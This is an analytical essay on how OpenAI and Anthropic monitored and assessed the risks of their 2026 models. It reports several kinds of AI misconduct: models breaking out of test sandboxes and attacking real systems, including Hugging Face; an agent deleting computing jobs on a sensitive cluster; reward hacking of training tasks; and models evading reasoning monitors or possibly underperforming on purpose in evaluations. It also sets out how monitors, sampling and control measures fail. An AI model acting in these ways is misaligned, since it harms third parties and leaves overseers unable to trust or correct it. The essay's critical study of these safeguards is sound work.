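People disagree about what caused the loss of monitorability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which part of the model's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported this of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI considers the loss mostly or entirely unrelated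 to recurrent depth, but the essay's author doubts this.

As with corrosion, the forecast depends on the cause. If recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor, a later model that used more of it would probably be even harder to monitor. If Astra has instead become better at controlling what it writes, any more capable model may weaken the monitoring, whatever its architecture.

### Relying on alignment instead

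OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests mainly on *alignment*, which means training the model not to misbehave. The company calls alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, another LessWrong essay, reports that OpenAI also says there is no substitute for alignment in the system card, its longer account of Astra's tests and risks. The essay argues that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost.

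OpenAI's evidence for better alignment includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning, weaker monitoring could produce the same result. If the monitors caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while behaving just as badly. OpenAI also cites a new set of alignment evaluations, and some misbehaviour is visible in a model's actions whatever its reasoning looks like.

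OpenAI points out that Astra evaded the monitors largely in tests where it was instructed to. This is a good reason to expect less misbehaviour in ordinary use, but it is little evidence of whether the monitor works. Anyone judging the monitor would have to assume that the model is trying to evade it, just as a plant assumes that the pipe has broken. On that assumption, the monitor cannot be relied on to catch deliberate underperformance in tests.

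The release therefore looks more like permission to run with one of two safety trains out of service than a finding that a degraded component is operable. A nuclear plant gets that permission for a fixed period. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating, but its overview gives no expiry date and no level of monitorability at which the company would withdraw the model.

OpenAI increased its monitoring to cover all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company had promised additional monitoring of the same reasoning that had become harder to monitor. Wider monitoring can still help. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the harmful tasks it checks, but checks only a quarter of them, catches 20 per cent overall, while one that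 checks them all and catches half catches 50 per cent. It would help much less with a model that had learned to evade the monitor everywhere.

### Ratings that pass from one model to the next

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models in words rather than numbers. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), the company supported its risk rating for Opus 5 by comparing the model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated "very low". Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

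If a new model is less capable than one already assessed and has the same habits, it should be no more dangerous, and repeating the full assessment would add little. But any error in the earlier model's rating carries over to the new one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay, raises this problem about Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for that model because it did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

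The label "very low" also obscured increases in risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rates alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the full rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Without a number or a stated upper limit for "very low", a reader cannot tell how much higher the risk was or how much room remained before the next category.

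Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", in a risk report covering the period to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it was less certain of them. In the terms used for the steel supports, its best estimate had not changed but the spread had widened. That is a sound reason to lower confidence, but Anthropic did not say how much uncertainty would make the risk unacceptable.

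In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz examines the report's argument claim by claim. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving signs. It accepts that if this claim is false, several later ones fail too, including some about catching misbehaviour in time. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, in which a model with covert capabilities might conceal them. He agrees with the "low" rating because of that uncertainty.

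Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He also thinks developers should need much stronger grounds to relax a limit that a model is about to cross.

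Anthropic's judgements have a review date of sorts, because the company plans to follow its first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, with a new one every three to six months.

### How much the monitors see

A monitor's catch rate in tests applies only to the traffic it examines. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, lists the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's two after-the-fact monitors examined.

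| Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from agents in common software | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other tool-using traffic | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. If a monitor sampled whole tasks and caught 90 per cent of the harmful ones it read, it would still catch only 0.18 per cent of all the harmful tasks in that traffic.

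If the monitor samples single tool calls, its chance of reading at least one call in a 500-call task is higher, at about 63 per cent, though that call may look harmless. Sampling can therefore reveal behaviour that appears in thousands of tasks, but it is a poor way to stop a rare and serious action. Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

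### Safeguards that nobody knew were off

Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so that record could not show that the safeguard was missing.

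Anthropic later had another model search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

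The sample of 30 contained no bad cases, but there could still be as many as 35 among the 378, at 95 per cent confidence. The 378 matter because Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, where a testing role would have been enough. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations the search missed.

The classifiers had blocked nothing on this traffic, so their capacity was zero, and Anthropic's argument was about how likely harm was. Such an argument can show how serious the lapse was, but not that the safeguard was operable. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered these platforms.

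In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's monitoring did not cover this employee's use or the agents that the first agent started. One of those agents deleted many computing jobs, which is how staff learned of the problem. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to clear only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

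### Training errors that can damage a monitor

Developers try not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because the model could learn to hide its real reasoning. Both companies have accidentally given such rewards or penalties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found the error in a fraction of its training runs and traced it to several misconfigurations.

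Developers cannot easily measure this damage from the monitor's alarms, because a model will set off fewer of them whether it behaves well or has learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. They need other evidence, such as tests in which they already know that the model has misbehaved and can check whether its reasoning reveals it.

OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and judged that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had caused. For example, if news of the error had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 2 to 7 per cent, the evidence would bring it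 back down to 3 per cent. Few other published judgements include an estimate of the remaining doubt.

Anthropic had a broader problem with its training tasks. Some rewarded cheating, and by spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only once they had been fixed. Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks had stayed in training longer than they should have.

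Around this time, Anthropic published a risk table that lists the clean-up and monitoring of training tasks among the protections behind a "very low" rating. Readers of the table could not have known that this protection was under strain.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it practice targets inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should be isolated from outside systems. They often switch off the model's own cyber safeguards for these tests to see what it can do. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. An outside partner had built all the environments and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

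Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. In effect, it had presumed that layer was operable. It now wants the configuration verified before every evaluation, and it asks partners to have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real runs begin.

The company then tested whether other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

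| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Cyber classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product | Would have blocked two |
| New after-the-fact monitors that read the model's reasoning | Caught two, missed the one with Claude Mythos 5 |

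These results support Anthropic's view that ordinary customers had protection that the tests lacked. OpenAI makes a similar claim about an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Both companies tested their own safeguards against incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching new ones. Those safeguards also give no protection during tests that run without them.

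The missed case shows how one cause can defeat two layers. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The monitor read that reasoning and also treated the environment as simulated, so it found no real harm in the attack.

Anthropic had made a related mistake in July, when it called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier account and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

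Anthropic also recreated the situation in simulation for newer models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The lower figure is consistent with the July finding that Opus 5 had no *new* concerning properties, but few readers would have inferred a rate of 30 per cent from that phrase. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was correct.

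### Pauses and the conditions for restarting

Both companies also stopped work when they no longer trusted a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that had failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks. It then restored access for limited use.

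After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI said a significant number of other Astra workloads would stay paused until they met its new security standard.

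Anthropic suspended its partners' cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It told Axios that it used the training pauses to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks still had to wait for a manual review or a better classifier.

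In these cases the companies came close to the nuclear industry's practice of declaring equipment inoperable until someone restores it. They had to meet a condition before restarting, so a slow repair meant a longer pause. OpenAI applied the same principle to individual alerts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it halts a process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Work therefore stops when staff are unsure, whereas NASA engineers had to prove danger before anyone would act. However, the companies wrote these conditions themselves and decided when they had met them.

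### What outsiders have checked

AISI ran the most direct independent test of how alignment holds up without its usual safeguards. In late July it ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that in ten runs, or about 8 per cent, a model acted on its own against real targets. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. A single challenge cannot give a general failure rate, and neither Opus 5 nor Astra appears in these figures. But the result makes it hard to argue that alignment alone is sufficient for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at least in cyber tests.

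A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerned the demand on Anthropic's safeguards rather than their capacity. It examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very low risk from automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. METR found that the section did not adequately support the conclusion.

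Such reviews depend on access to internal information. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, it received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four sandbox incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

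Anthropic's own searches show why an outside check is useful. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, it found transcripts the scan had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Outsiders still lack the figures needed to calculate an error rate. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of the risk reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.
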